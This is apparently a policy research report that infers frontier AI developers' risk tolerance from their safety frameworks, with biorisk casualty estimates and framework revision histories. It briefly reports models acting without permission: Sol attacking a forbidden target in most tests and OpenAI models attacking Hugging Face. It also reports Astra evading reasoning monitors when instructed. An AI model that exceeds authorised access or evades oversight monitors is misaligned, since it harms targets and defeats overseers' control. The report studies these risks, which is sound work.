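OpenAI was most worried about criminals misusing Astra and about Astra acting without permission. It tested the second by giving models very hard or impossible hacking tasks alongside a tempting but forbidden target. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the forbidden target in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test around the Hugging Face attack, and the result doesn't establish how Astra would behave in situations that look very different.

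The risks that OpenAI knowingly accepted are unusually well documented. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors check for misbehaviour, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when researchers told it to. The UK AI Security Institute also found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but ran out of time to test whether it could do so during long tasks. OpenAI warned that its monitors could miss misbehaviour or catch it only after some harm had occurred.

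OpenAI's leadership decided that the remaining risk was acceptable anyway, so OpenAI tolerates at least as much risk as it believed Astra still posed. The internal Safeguards Report should contain an assessment of that risk, but the published summary gives no probability of a severe attack. OpenAI's August and September announcements don't cite a rival's model as a reason for the release, so the competitor clause probably doesn't explain the decision.

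### What Astra does to the ranking

The case suggests that OpenAI is cautious about when it acts on its threshold. OpenAI began restricting Astra before it had confirmed the rating, and it may have applied the Critical label early. Its own experts watched Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system without human guidance. But Irregular, a security company that tested the model independently, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. Since the threshold concerns hardened systems, OpenAI could have cited those results as a reason to delay the label.

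The case weakens the ranking as a guide to what OpenAI accepts after a threshold is crossed. OpenAI paused part of the work, and the largest run resumed three weeks after the first announcement. Before that, halting development had looked like the strictest response in any of the four frameworks and the best evidence of a real limit. In effect, the Critical threshold required better safeguards, much as the High threshold does, but with more disruption and a higher standard of proof. R(c∗) at Critical was therefore not the most risk OpenAI would ever accept, unless the new safeguards reduced Astra's risk below that level.

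This case doesn't show whether OpenAI accepts more risk than Google or Meta would. Neither company has publicly faced the same decision with a comparable model. Meta's rule would have required it to reduce such a model's risk to a moderate level, and OpenAI may believe it did this with its own model.

OpenAI's next decision provides better evidence of an upper limit on the risk it accepts. On 28 September, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version of the model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the version "didn't quite meet the bar". The new version was more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorized behaviour. No new capability threshold explains the decision, since the released Astra was already Critical. OpenAI had safeguards and a nearly finished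 product, but still judged the residual risk too high.

OpenAI's tolerance for misaligned behaviour in the autumn of 2026 lay between the risk it saw in GPT-6 Astra, which it accepted, and the risk it saw in GPT-6.1 Astra, which it refused. This range would be informative if OpenAI published its estimate of the risk from each model, although its motives may have been mixed. Beaumont notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when companies faced new pressure over how people could abuse their models. A company in that position might refuse a risk that it would have accepted at a quieter time.

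## Putting numbers on the implied tolerance

The lower bound on a developer's tolerance is the harm that a model just below its threshold would cause. For known biological weapons, an outsider can estimate that harm from four inputs:

Expected extra deaths a year = attempts a year × added chance of success × deaths per success × share of risk that safeguards leave

| Input | Meaning | Who could know it |
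|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | How many people spend at least a month trying to make and release a dangerous virus | Police and intelligence agencies, in part |
| Added chance of success | How much the model raises the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic | Developers and researchers who run laboratory trials, for the early stages only |
| Deaths per success | How many people such an epidemic kills | Epidemiologists, from natural epidemics |
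| Share that safeguards leave | The fraction of the added harm that gets past the developer's precautions | Developers, and outsiders they allow to test |

The last input is 1 just below the threshold, where the framework requires no extra safeguards, and falls once a model crosses.

The formula assumes that the model doesn't change the number of attempts. If more people try because success looks more likely, the result will be too low.

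### What forecasters expect

The broadest survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. With at least 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

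Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025, three months before OpenAI first treated a model as High for biology. If the median expert was right, OpenAI accepted about 1,200 expected deaths a year from a model it considered below the threshold. This estimate is likely too high, because experts who imagined AI passing a hard test probably imagined other advances too, and those would account for part of the increase.

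### What a laboratory trial measured

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly measured part of the added chance of success. Its 153 novices had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to complete tasks that model the construction of a virus. Half had only the internet, and half could also use leading AI models without their safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

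With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled results across all tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures before failing.

The models came from mid-2025, about when Anthropic and OpenAI first applied their weapons safeguards as a precaution. The trial therefore gives a rough idea of how much models helped novices when these companies decided to apply those safeguards. It is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

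In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Scale Labs and its partners found that novices with AI beat trained experts on several computer-based benchmarks. An outsider who estimated the added chance of success from those scores would get a far higher figure than one who used laboratory results.

Forecasters expected more from the laboratory trial too. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median prediction was that 27% of novices with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the core tasks.

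The same people gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, counting outbreaks from laboratory accidents. A quarter of them said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. The median fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after seeing the results. It rose to 0.7% when they imagined a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% succeeded without it. They thus expected a fivefold increase in novices' success rate in the laboratory to roughly double the risk of an outbreak, since much of that risk doesn't come from novices with AI.

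### Published risk models

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) contains the most detailed public model. It covers one scenario, an epidemic started by one person or a group of up to five. Righetti used case studies, comparisons with other crimes, interviews and the institute's survey to estimate six inputs: how many people have the education and money, how many could make a virus, how many could avoid detection and release it, how many would try, how often a release would start an epidemic, and how many people would die.

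The model gives a 0.15% yearly chance of such an epidemic without further advances in AI, and 1.05% if AI enables 10% more science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus and also helps them plan an attack. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a 90% range of about 1,000 to 305,000 for the higher figure. Six experts and five forecasters reviewed a draft and made their own estimates. Their median estimate rose from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths, but they had seen Righetti's figures first and may have stayed close to them.

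Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, are more sceptical. They applied a similar method, developed by the research group SaferAI, to biological and cyber thresholds. They estimated that the most advanced models would add $67.9 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks if anyone could use them through a public interface. The baseline behind this estimate could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, but any value in that range gives a result far above their $1 billion reference line.

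For biology, they declined to give a number. Attempts are so rare that nobody has observed a yearly rate, no full attack of this kind has succeeded, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts can state their beliefs more carefully, but there are no outcomes to check them against. Even for cyberattacks, which have plenty of records, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) advises against using its exact figures for decisions. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the paper's nine scenarios, and no single input explained the increase.

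These are good reasons not to set policy by the estimate below, but it can still show which inputs matter most and whether a difference in wording has a large effect compared with them.

### One estimate for novices

The estimate uses Righetti's ranges for science and engineering graduates, the group closest to the novices in OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds. About 20 million of these graduates have enough money to try, and Righetti thinks that about 0.03 per million would try in a given year, which gives about 0.6 attempts a year. That rate depends partly on a judgement about which past attackers might have chosen a virus if they could have made one.

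Because neither company specifies how much help a model must give to cross its threshold, the estimate assumes that a model crosses it by doubling a novice's chance of making the virus. Righetti puts that chance at 1% without AI, so doubling it adds one percentage point.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 0.06 | 0.6 | 6 | Righetti's judgement |
| Added chance of making the virus | 0.1 points | 1 point | 4 points | Assumed doubling of Righetti's baseline |
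| Chance of avoiding detection and releasing it | 10% | 26% | 70% | Righetti's judgement |
| Chance that a release starts an epidemic | 10% | 20% | 40% | Righetti's judgement, largely from private conversations |
| Deaths per epidemic | 100,000 | 2.5 million | 10 million | Righetti's range, from natural epidemics |
| Share that safeguards leave | 1 | 1 | 1 | Follows from being below the threshold |
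| Extra epidemics | 1 in 1.7 million years | 1 in 3,200 years | 1 in 15 years | Product of the first four rows |
| Expected extra deaths a year | 0.06 | 780 | 670,000 | Product of all six inputs |

The second, third and fourth rows together make up the added chance of success, which is about 5 in 10,000 per attempt in the middle case.

Some of these inputs are questionable even as best guesses. Righetti's tables give 26% or 33% for the third row, while the text gives 50%. In the trial, 6.6% of novices without AI completed the core tasks, well above the 1% baseline, though they worked on a harmless virus and had their materials supplied. Anterola and colleagues warn that multiplying the probabilities of each stage understates the risk when attackers can complete a stage in more than one way. If two independent routes each have a 20% chance of working, an attacker who can try both has a 36%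 chance of success.

The low and high columns are extremes, because every input would have to be at the same end of its range. A fairer range comes from treating the inputs as independent and lognormally distributed (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), with the low and high figures as their 5th and 95th percentiles. 90% of combinations then fall between about 4 and 10,000 deaths a year. The median is 200, but the average is about 3,500, because a few very bad combinations account for most of the deaths.

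Comparing published estimates requires checking which of these figures each one uses. Righetti's estimates of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths are medians, so the averages would be higher.

### Changing one input at a time

Starting from the middle case of 780 deaths, the result changes as follows:

| Input changed | Deaths at the low value | Deaths at the high value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 78 | 7,800 | 100 |
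| Deaths per epidemic | 31 | 3,100 | 100 |
| Added chance of making the virus | 78 | 3,100 | 40 |
| Share that safeguards leave, 0.11 to 1 | 82 | 780 | 10 |
| Chance of avoiding detection and releasing it | 300 | 2,100 | 7 |
| Chance that a release starts an epidemic | 390 | 1,560 | 4 |

The number of attempts is one of the two inputs that matter most, and it is the hardest for a developer to find out. Public records may miss most attempts. Righetti found about eight public cases involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, but some experts believed that more than ten people a year intended to use it.

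The figure of 0.11 for safeguards comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. Experts put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, and at 0.4% if developers also prevented jailbreaks and the law required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The baseline risk is 0.3%, so the two measures cut the added risk from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1, or about 11% of what it was. Developers don't control DNA screening, so their own safeguards would presumably leave more of the added risk in place.

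Changing inputs one at a time also misses how they interact. If a model made novices both more capable and more willing to try, the two effects would multiply. Righetti finds that expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if graduates' success rate alone rises to 10%, but exceed 100,000 if their willingness also rises to one attempt per million people.

### Uncertain inputs against different wording

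Differences in wording change the estimate by much less than the uncertain inputs do. OpenAI's High threshold concerns help with making a weapon, while Anthropic's may require help with both making and using one. Suppose "help" means doubling the chance of success at each required stage. A model at OpenAI's threshold would then double the overall chance of success, and one at Anthropic's would quadruple it. The increase is three times as large for Anthropic, so its estimate is 2,340 deaths a year, compared with 780 for OpenAI.

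Reading a single clause strictly can change the estimate by more than that. If "enables" in OpenAI's threshold means that 10% more graduates can make the virus, as in Righetti's scenario, the middle figure is 7,800 deaths rather than 780.

Thresholds also differ in whom they cover. Righetti estimates that biologists with doctorates would make only 0.045 attempts a year, but that 20% of them could already make a virus. A model that doubled their chance of success would add about 2,900 expected deaths a year, nearly four times as many as a model that doubled novices' chance. This supports Meta's decision to have a threshold for skilled groups. It also means the novice figure could seriously understate the risk that a company without such a threshold accepts.

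These wording differences change the number of deaths a developer accepts by factors of about three, ten and five. The uncertain inputs matter far more, because their 90% range spans a factor of more than 2,500.

Errors in these assumptions affect a comparison between developers less, because the developers face the same attackers and viruses. If attempts are ten times as common as the middle case assumes, OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures both rise tenfold, and the ratio between them remains three. That difference could disappear only if the companies' own beliefs differ, and Parry and colleagues found disagreements far larger than threefold among people who study the subject.

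### Likelihood and severity on one graph

The 780 deaths are an average over many years, most of which would have no epidemic at all. The same average fits very different risks:

| Deaths in each event | Frequency that averages 780 deaths a year |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 13 years |
| 2.5 million | 1 in 3,200 years |
| 100 million | 1 in 128,000 years |

A frequency-consequence curve shows likelihood and severity separately. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, n, and the vertical axis gives F(n), how often events with at least n deaths happen. The curve falls from left to right because any event that kills a million people also counts as one that kills at least a thousand. Koessler and colleagues note that a risk limit can consist of several pairs of likelihood and severity, and such a limit can be drawn as a line on this graph. A model is acceptable if its curve stays on or below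 that line.

The area under a model's curve equals its expected deaths a year. If that area is 780, then for every n:

F(n) ≤ 780 / n

The model can't cause events that kill at least a million people more often than once in about 1,300 years, since those events alone would otherwise average more than 780 deaths a year. The formula therefore rules out everything above a sloping line on the graph but doesn't determine where the model's curve lies below it. The developer's limit has to be at least as high as that curve, but because the curve's position is unknown, an outsider can't work out any point on the limit from one threshold.

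Other evidence can narrow the region. An outsider who accepts Righetti's range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths per epidemic can rule out the small, frequent attacks in the first row of the table. A second threshold for a different size of attack would also help. Google's separate levels for significant and severe harm could provide one if Google gave figures for them.

Some published measures combine the size of a harm with how often it happens, or leave one of the two out. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (Kim and Potluri, 2025) proposes a score for AI systems that resembles expected casualties per incident, which doesn't depend on how often incidents happen. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths in the main scenario at about $100 billion a year and concludes that the scenario meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But that definition concerns only the size of a harm, whereas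 Righetti's figure is an average that includes years without an epidemic.

### Explicit limits in other industries

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The middle case is slightly more frequent, at 1 in 3,200 a year, and the epidemic would kill 50,000 times as many people. By this standard, a developer that released a model just below the threshold would far exceed the risk the regulator allows at an industrial site.

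The same estimate looks safe by the British nuclear industry's "broadly acceptable" limit of 1 in a million a year. Spread over 8 billion people, 780 deaths a year gives each person an annual risk of about 1 in 10 million, a tenth of that limit.

The two results conflict because a limit on individual risk doesn't reflect how many people are exposed or whether they die together. The nuclear limit applies to people near one plant. If everyone on Earth faced an annual risk of 1 in a million, 8,000 people would die each year on average, which could mean an epidemic that killed 2.5 million every 300 years or so. An epidemic of that size would also overwhelm hospitals and disrupt food supplies, and there might be no unaffected region left to send help. Regulators often set a separate limit for society as a whole because it has to allow for these effects.

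Aviation measures risk per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues cite the American rule that a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per hour. At that rate, an aircraft flying nonstop for a year would have a 1 in 114,000 chance of such a failure. That is about 1/36 of the probability in the middle case, even though the accident would kill hundreds of people rather than millions. But the rule doesn't limit the total risk from all aircraft. With 10,000 in the air at all times, the same rate would produce a failure about every 11 years. A limit for each AI model would have the same weakness if many companies released models that just met it.

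These industries also set their limits openly and can check many of their estimates against accident records. The figure for AI is an outsider's inference about a lower bound, so a figure above a nuclear or aviation limit doesn't prove that a developer knowingly accepted more risk than those industries do. But a developer that shared the middle estimate would have to explain the size of the gap.

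### A form for reporting the result

A single number would hide most of these choices. An outsider should report a range, the assumptions behind it, and the change in an input that would reverse the ranking of two developers. For OpenAI's threshold compared with Anthropic's, a completed form might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threshold | OpenAI's High threshold for known biological weapons |
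| What the figures measure | The risk from a model just below the threshold, a lower bound on tolerance |
| Likelihood | 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 200 a year, with a middle estimate of 1 in 3,200 |
| Severity | 100,000 to 10 million deaths per epidemic |
| Expected deaths | 4 to 10,000 a year, with a middle estimate of 780 |
| Main assumptions | The threshold means a doubling of novices' chance of making a virus; the model doesn't prompt more attempts; the inputs are independent; OpenAI's beliefs fall within these ranges |
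| Harm left out | Chemical weapons, diseases that don't spread between people, larger groups, and help to skilled individuals |
| Ranking | OpenAI's figure is a third of Anthropic's, if Anthropic's threshold requires help with both making and using a weapon |
| What would remove the gap | Anthropic's threshold requires help with only one stage |
| What would reverse the ranking | OpenAI expects more than three times as many attempts a year as Anthropic does, with all other beliefs the same |

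## Ruling out other reasons why thresholds differ

Two developers with the same risk tolerance could still set different thresholds because one has poorer tests, more cautious lawyers or a different product. Companies differ in all of these ways at once, so these explanations are hard to separate when we compare one company with another. Successive versions of one company's framework are better evidence. When OpenAI rewrites a threshold, for example, its business is much the same as before, so fewer things could have caused the change.

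A company might revise a threshold because its risk tolerance, its beliefs about risk, its ability to measure danger, or its competition has changed. If the company has a single tolerance T and sets each hazard's threshold where R(c∗) = T, a rise in T should raise all of its thresholds. A new belief about one hazard should move only that hazard's threshold.

### OpenAI from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four levels of risk for each hazard, from Low to Critical. In 2025, OpenAI kept only High and Critical and changed most of the definitions.

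| Part of the framework | 2023 | 2025 | When OpenAI acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Harm to "many individuals", or hundreds of billions of dollars | Harm to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Unclear |
| Weapons, High | Helps novices create a threat, or enables an expert to develop a novel one | Helps novices create a known threat | Later |
| Weapons, Critical | Several routes, including help that enables "anyone" to create a known threat | The same routes without that one | Later |
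| Cyberattacks, Critical | Zero-days "across all software projects", or novel attacks | Zero-days in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or novel attacks | Earlier |
| AI research, Critical | Fully autonomous research, such as finding a twofold gain in efficiency | A superhuman research scientist, or five times the 2024 pace | Later |
| Persuasion | Four levels | Removed | Not under this framework |

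OpenAI lowered its Critical threshold for cyberattacks and raised most of the others, so a general rise in risk tolerance can't explain the whole revision, though it might explain part of it if OpenAI had also become more worried about cyberattacks. Better understanding could also explain the changes, since OpenAI had called its 2023 levels "speculative" and promised to refine them.

Although most of the framework dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the change to its cyber threshold affected a classification in 2026. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical because it could find and exploit flaws in many well-protected systems, which would not have met the 2023 wording of "all software projects".

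OpenAI also changed its rule for releasing models. In 2023, it promised to deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and to continue developing one only if it scored "high" or below. OpenAI repeated this promise in an update for the Paris AI summit in February 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), two months before dropping it.

OpenAI's old risk score described a model after safeguards, whereas its new High label describes one before them. Fortune (2025) therefore made the change in OpenAI's policy sound larger than it was when it reported that the company would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". Both versions of the policy allow OpenAI to release a dangerous model once safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

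The old limit was clearer, though, because it required residual risk to stay below the risk at the old High threshold, while "sufficiently minimize" gives no reference point. Like the old limit, Meta's current rule has one, since it ties residual risk to that of a moderate model.

OpenAI had a technical reason to abandon the old rule. Under that rule, it had scored safeguarded models by rerunning the capability tests on them, which it now called a "flawed approach". Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 dangerous test questions, but a jailbreak gets answers to 90 of them. The old test would make the model look almost harmless, even though an attacker using the jailbreak could get most of the answers.

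OpenAI's reason for removing the medium level is less convincing. It wrote that the low and medium levels were "not operationally involved" in its work, although medium had been the limit for release. It may have meant that the limit had never blocked a release, since it said its models had so far been too weak to need safeguards. But three months later it treated a model as High for the first time, so the limit was about to matter.

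Competition also played a part, since OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the clause on rivals' releases among the main changes. The evidence therefore supports changes in both measurement and competition, but does not show whether OpenAI's tolerance changed too.

The timing raises similar doubts about persuasion. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that OpenAI's recent models had reached medium in this category. Reaching the next level would have blocked their release, unless safeguards brought the score back down. OpenAI explained that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the solutions had to come from society as a whole. That is a belief, and Google evidently disagrees, because its framework has a level for harmful manipulation.

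### Anthropic's versions 2.2, 3.0 and 3.4

| Part of the policy | 2.2 (May 2025) | 3.0 (February 2026) | 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | An implied promise to pause if risks would exceed acceptable levels | No such general promise | Would "strongly consider" pausing |
| AI research | Automate an entry-level researcher's work, or dramatically accelerate scaling | Compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Replace all research staff, or double the pace of progress |
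| Novel weapons | Substantial help for moderately resourced state programmes | Significant help towards damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 | Replace scarce specialists, for harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Cyberattacks | Under "active assessment", with no formal threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

For AI research, Anthropic clearly raised the capability level at which it first has to act. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. According to GovAI, version 3.0 drops both the threshold and the commitment to make this case.

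Anthropic's later edits to the same threshold look more like attempts to define it better. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its normal pace without AI tools, but the tools keep it at the normal pace. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, but Anthropic decided in July 2026 that this wouldn't count, because the trend might just be continuing. It wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

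In 2026, Anthropic lowered the severity requirement in its novel-weapons threshold but narrowed the kind of help that counts. These changes have opposite effects, so the wording alone doesn't show whether Anthropic acts earlier or later overall. Anthropic said it wanted to track the threat better, which suggests that its beliefs changed.

Anthropic gave no reason in version 3.0 for removing its references to cyber operations and to radiological and nuclear weapons. GovAI suggests that Anthropic may have come to think these were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

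### The collective-action argument

The largest change in version 3.0 was that Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause. It argued that the risk to society depends on every developer, so if one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

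The argument combines competition with a belief about what rivals would do. Suppose that Anthropic's next model would cause 10 expected deaths a year, and that if Anthropic paused, less careful rivals would cause 15 more. Releasing the model would then mean five fewer expected deaths a year, so a company could release it without tolerating more total harm than before. If the rivals would cause only two more deaths, the release would mean eight more expected deaths a year. Someone who sees only the release can't tell which figure Anthropic believes, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing the higher one.

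GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, accept that the collective-action problem is real but still think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have spurred governments to act, whereas a report that admits high risk while justifying a release would cause less alarm. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

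Williams and Freund add that, by its own logic, Anthropic should press harder for regulation. It has since done more of this. In November, its chief executive proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

On balance, Williams and Freund became more positive about the revision because Anthropic kept its existing protections and because they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain commitments it won't follow. The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. If so, the old thresholds revealed less about Anthropic's risk tolerance than they seemed to.

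Events in November 2026 give the point about incentives some support. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet its AI research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and announced a day later in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based the announcement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

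Anthropic was therefore willing to declare that it had crossed a threshold once doing so no longer implied a pause. But a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose such news. The wording had also changed since version 3.0, in which Anthropic referred to what "a model could" do. Under that wording, a finding about expected progress might not have counted.

Anthropic said it made the February revision because of competition, which was probably the main reason. Its written limit is now looser, but it is less clear whether its leaders' underlying tolerance for total harm has changed.

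### Google and Meta

Google's revisions mostly suggest that it would act earlier. For weapons, version 2.0 (May 2025) required a "substantial increase" in what an actor with few resources could do. In version 3.1 (April 2026), Google dropped that phrase, included actors with medium resources and added the Tracked level. Google may have become less tolerant of smaller attacks, or it may now expect more of them.

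Rivals influenced Google's text too, as the clause on relaxing security in version 3.0 (September 2025) showed.

Meta's main change, also in April 2026, was to replace "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute" in its threshold. Suppose two companies' models could each help a group build a weapon. Neither uniquely enables the attack, because the group could use the other, but both contribute substantially to it. Meta's old threshold therefore became harder to reach as rivals released similar models, and the new one largely avoids this.

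Anthropic gave rivals more weight in its policy in February 2026, and Meta gave them less two months later. Both companies faced much the same market, so competition doesn't push every framework in the same direction.

Meta also dropped its promise to stop developing a critical model that it couldn't make safe. More models now meet its threshold, but its response to the most dangerous ones is less drastic. A simple rise or fall in risk tolerance wouldn't produce this combination. Meta might have become more confident in its safeguards, or less willing to halt work that its rivals would continue.

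### Measurement limits and safety buffers

Companies have redrawn thresholds when their tests changed and dropped those they couldn't test, as they would if measurement determined the thresholds. Until October 2024, Anthropic's methods included a sixfold safety buffer. If a company tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a model at least six times below the danger level at one test will still be at least 1.5 times below it at the next. Anthropic replaced this rule with informal forecasts because the science was too immature for it to determine how large a buffer it needed.

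Anthropic and OpenAI also downgraded their thresholds for models that copy themselves and survive without help, but for different reasons. Anthropic's reason was a belief about risk. It wrote in October 2024 that such abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not require its stronger safeguards. Six months later, OpenAI said it downgraded its threshold because it did not yet understand the threat well enough.

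Measurement problems have the most direct support of the rival explanations, because companies repeatedly cite them as the reason and often name the test that failed. These problems explain which hazards have thresholds better than they explain how much harm a company accepts below those thresholds.

### Imitation between companies

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have followed. OpenAI published its first version three months later and acknowledged the existing Responsible Scaling Policies in it. In October 2024, Anthropic introduced separate reports on capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI adopted both kinds of report in 2025 and wrote in a footnote that this "parallels" Anthropic's policy. In the next footnote, it credited Meta's framework with helping shape its criteria for choosing hazards.

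Anthropic even promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if the safeguard is much better than its own and would cost no more to adopt.

Copying weakens any inference from agreement. Suppose that two developers who choose independently would set the same threshold 80% of the time if their tolerances matched and 20% of the time if they didn't. Agreement is then four times as likely with matching tolerances. Now suppose there is a 70% chance that one developer simply copied the other:

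- With matching tolerances, the chance of agreement is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 94%.
- With different tolerances, it is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 76%.

If copying is this likely, developers with the same risk tolerance are only 1.2 times as likely to set the same threshold as developers with different tolerances. Seeing matching thresholds would then make an initially undecided analyst only 55% confident that the developers share a tolerance, compared with 80% if they had chosen independently.

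When a developer borrows another's text, its changes are better evidence of its risk tolerance than the parts it keeps. OpenAI could have adopted Meta's criteria without much thought about its own tolerance, but it had to decide to leave out mass fraud, which Meta includes.

### Legal compliance

Laws don't seem to determine the thresholds. If they did, we would expect companies to use statutory figures and to revise their frameworks when new laws took effect. But Anthropic and OpenAI handle their legal duties in separate documents, and OpenAI left its main framework unchanged when it published its legal one. Company frameworks have also influenced laws. GovAI describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

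Law explains what companies disclose better than it explains why their thresholds differ. GovAI finds that the contents of Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly match the expectations in California's law and the EU's Code of Practice.

### Open and closed weights

A developer can monitor the users of a hosted model, ban them or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights. Suppose that two developers would each accept 10 expected deaths a year. If safeguards prevent 90% of the harm from a hosted model, its developer can release one that would cause up to 100 expected deaths a year without them. If safeguards prevent only 20% of the harm from a downloadable model, that limit falls to 12.5. The second developer would therefore refuse far more models, even though both have the same risk tolerance.

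The companies mostly account for differences in business model, such as whether they release weights, when they test a model. Like Meta, OpenAI suggests training models further as part of testing if it will release their weights. It also treats a later decision to release weights as a change that can require a new assessment. The business model therefore affects which models cross a threshold more than it affects the threshold's wording.

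Meta's practice of releasing downloadable models may have influenced its old standard, because a developer that gives its models away benefits from a rule that discounts whatever is already public. An analyst could check whether Meta's plans for downloadable models changed around April 2026, when it adopted the new standard.

### Deliberate vagueness

OpenAI and Anthropic have both added numbers to their thresholds, whereas a company that wanted to keep its options open would remove them as its models approached a threshold. OpenAI added the 2021 baseline for weapons and the fivefold pace for AI research. Anthropic's additions include the doubling of progress and the fivefold limit on cost. OpenAI did drop one useful number in 2025. Its old medium level for cyberattacks gave the example of a model that more than halved the time hackers needed for key tasks.

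The standards for safeguards use the vaguest language, such as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" and the "strong argument" that Anthropic recommends. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which safeguards will be enough, and concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment. The vagueness may reflect honest uncertainty, but it also gives developers convenient flexibility.

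Vague wording also lets a company and its critics read the same threshold differently. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to have crossed the Critical threshold. OpenAI evidently disagreed, because in September it said the first model it had placed at that level was Astra, which was not involved in the attack.

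### No single company-wide preference

Even within one company, different people may set the limits for different hazards. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, but its members serve one-year terms, its chair is expected to rotate, and the company's leaders can decide without it. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that biological and cyber risks now have separate owners and that "no single team now holds the whole picture".

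OpenAI wrote its current thresholds before this reorganization, so the split can't explain them. It could affect the next version and any decisions until then. But the chief executive or a designee still makes the final decision for every hazard, which should limit how far the tolerances drift apart. Outsiders have little direct evidence either way.

### Checks an analyst can run

One check is whether a company treats different hazards consistently, which requires an exchange rate between deaths and money. OpenAI defines severe harm as at least 2,000 deaths or grave injuries, or at least $200 billion in damage. If those two harms are equally bad, each death counts as much as $100 million.

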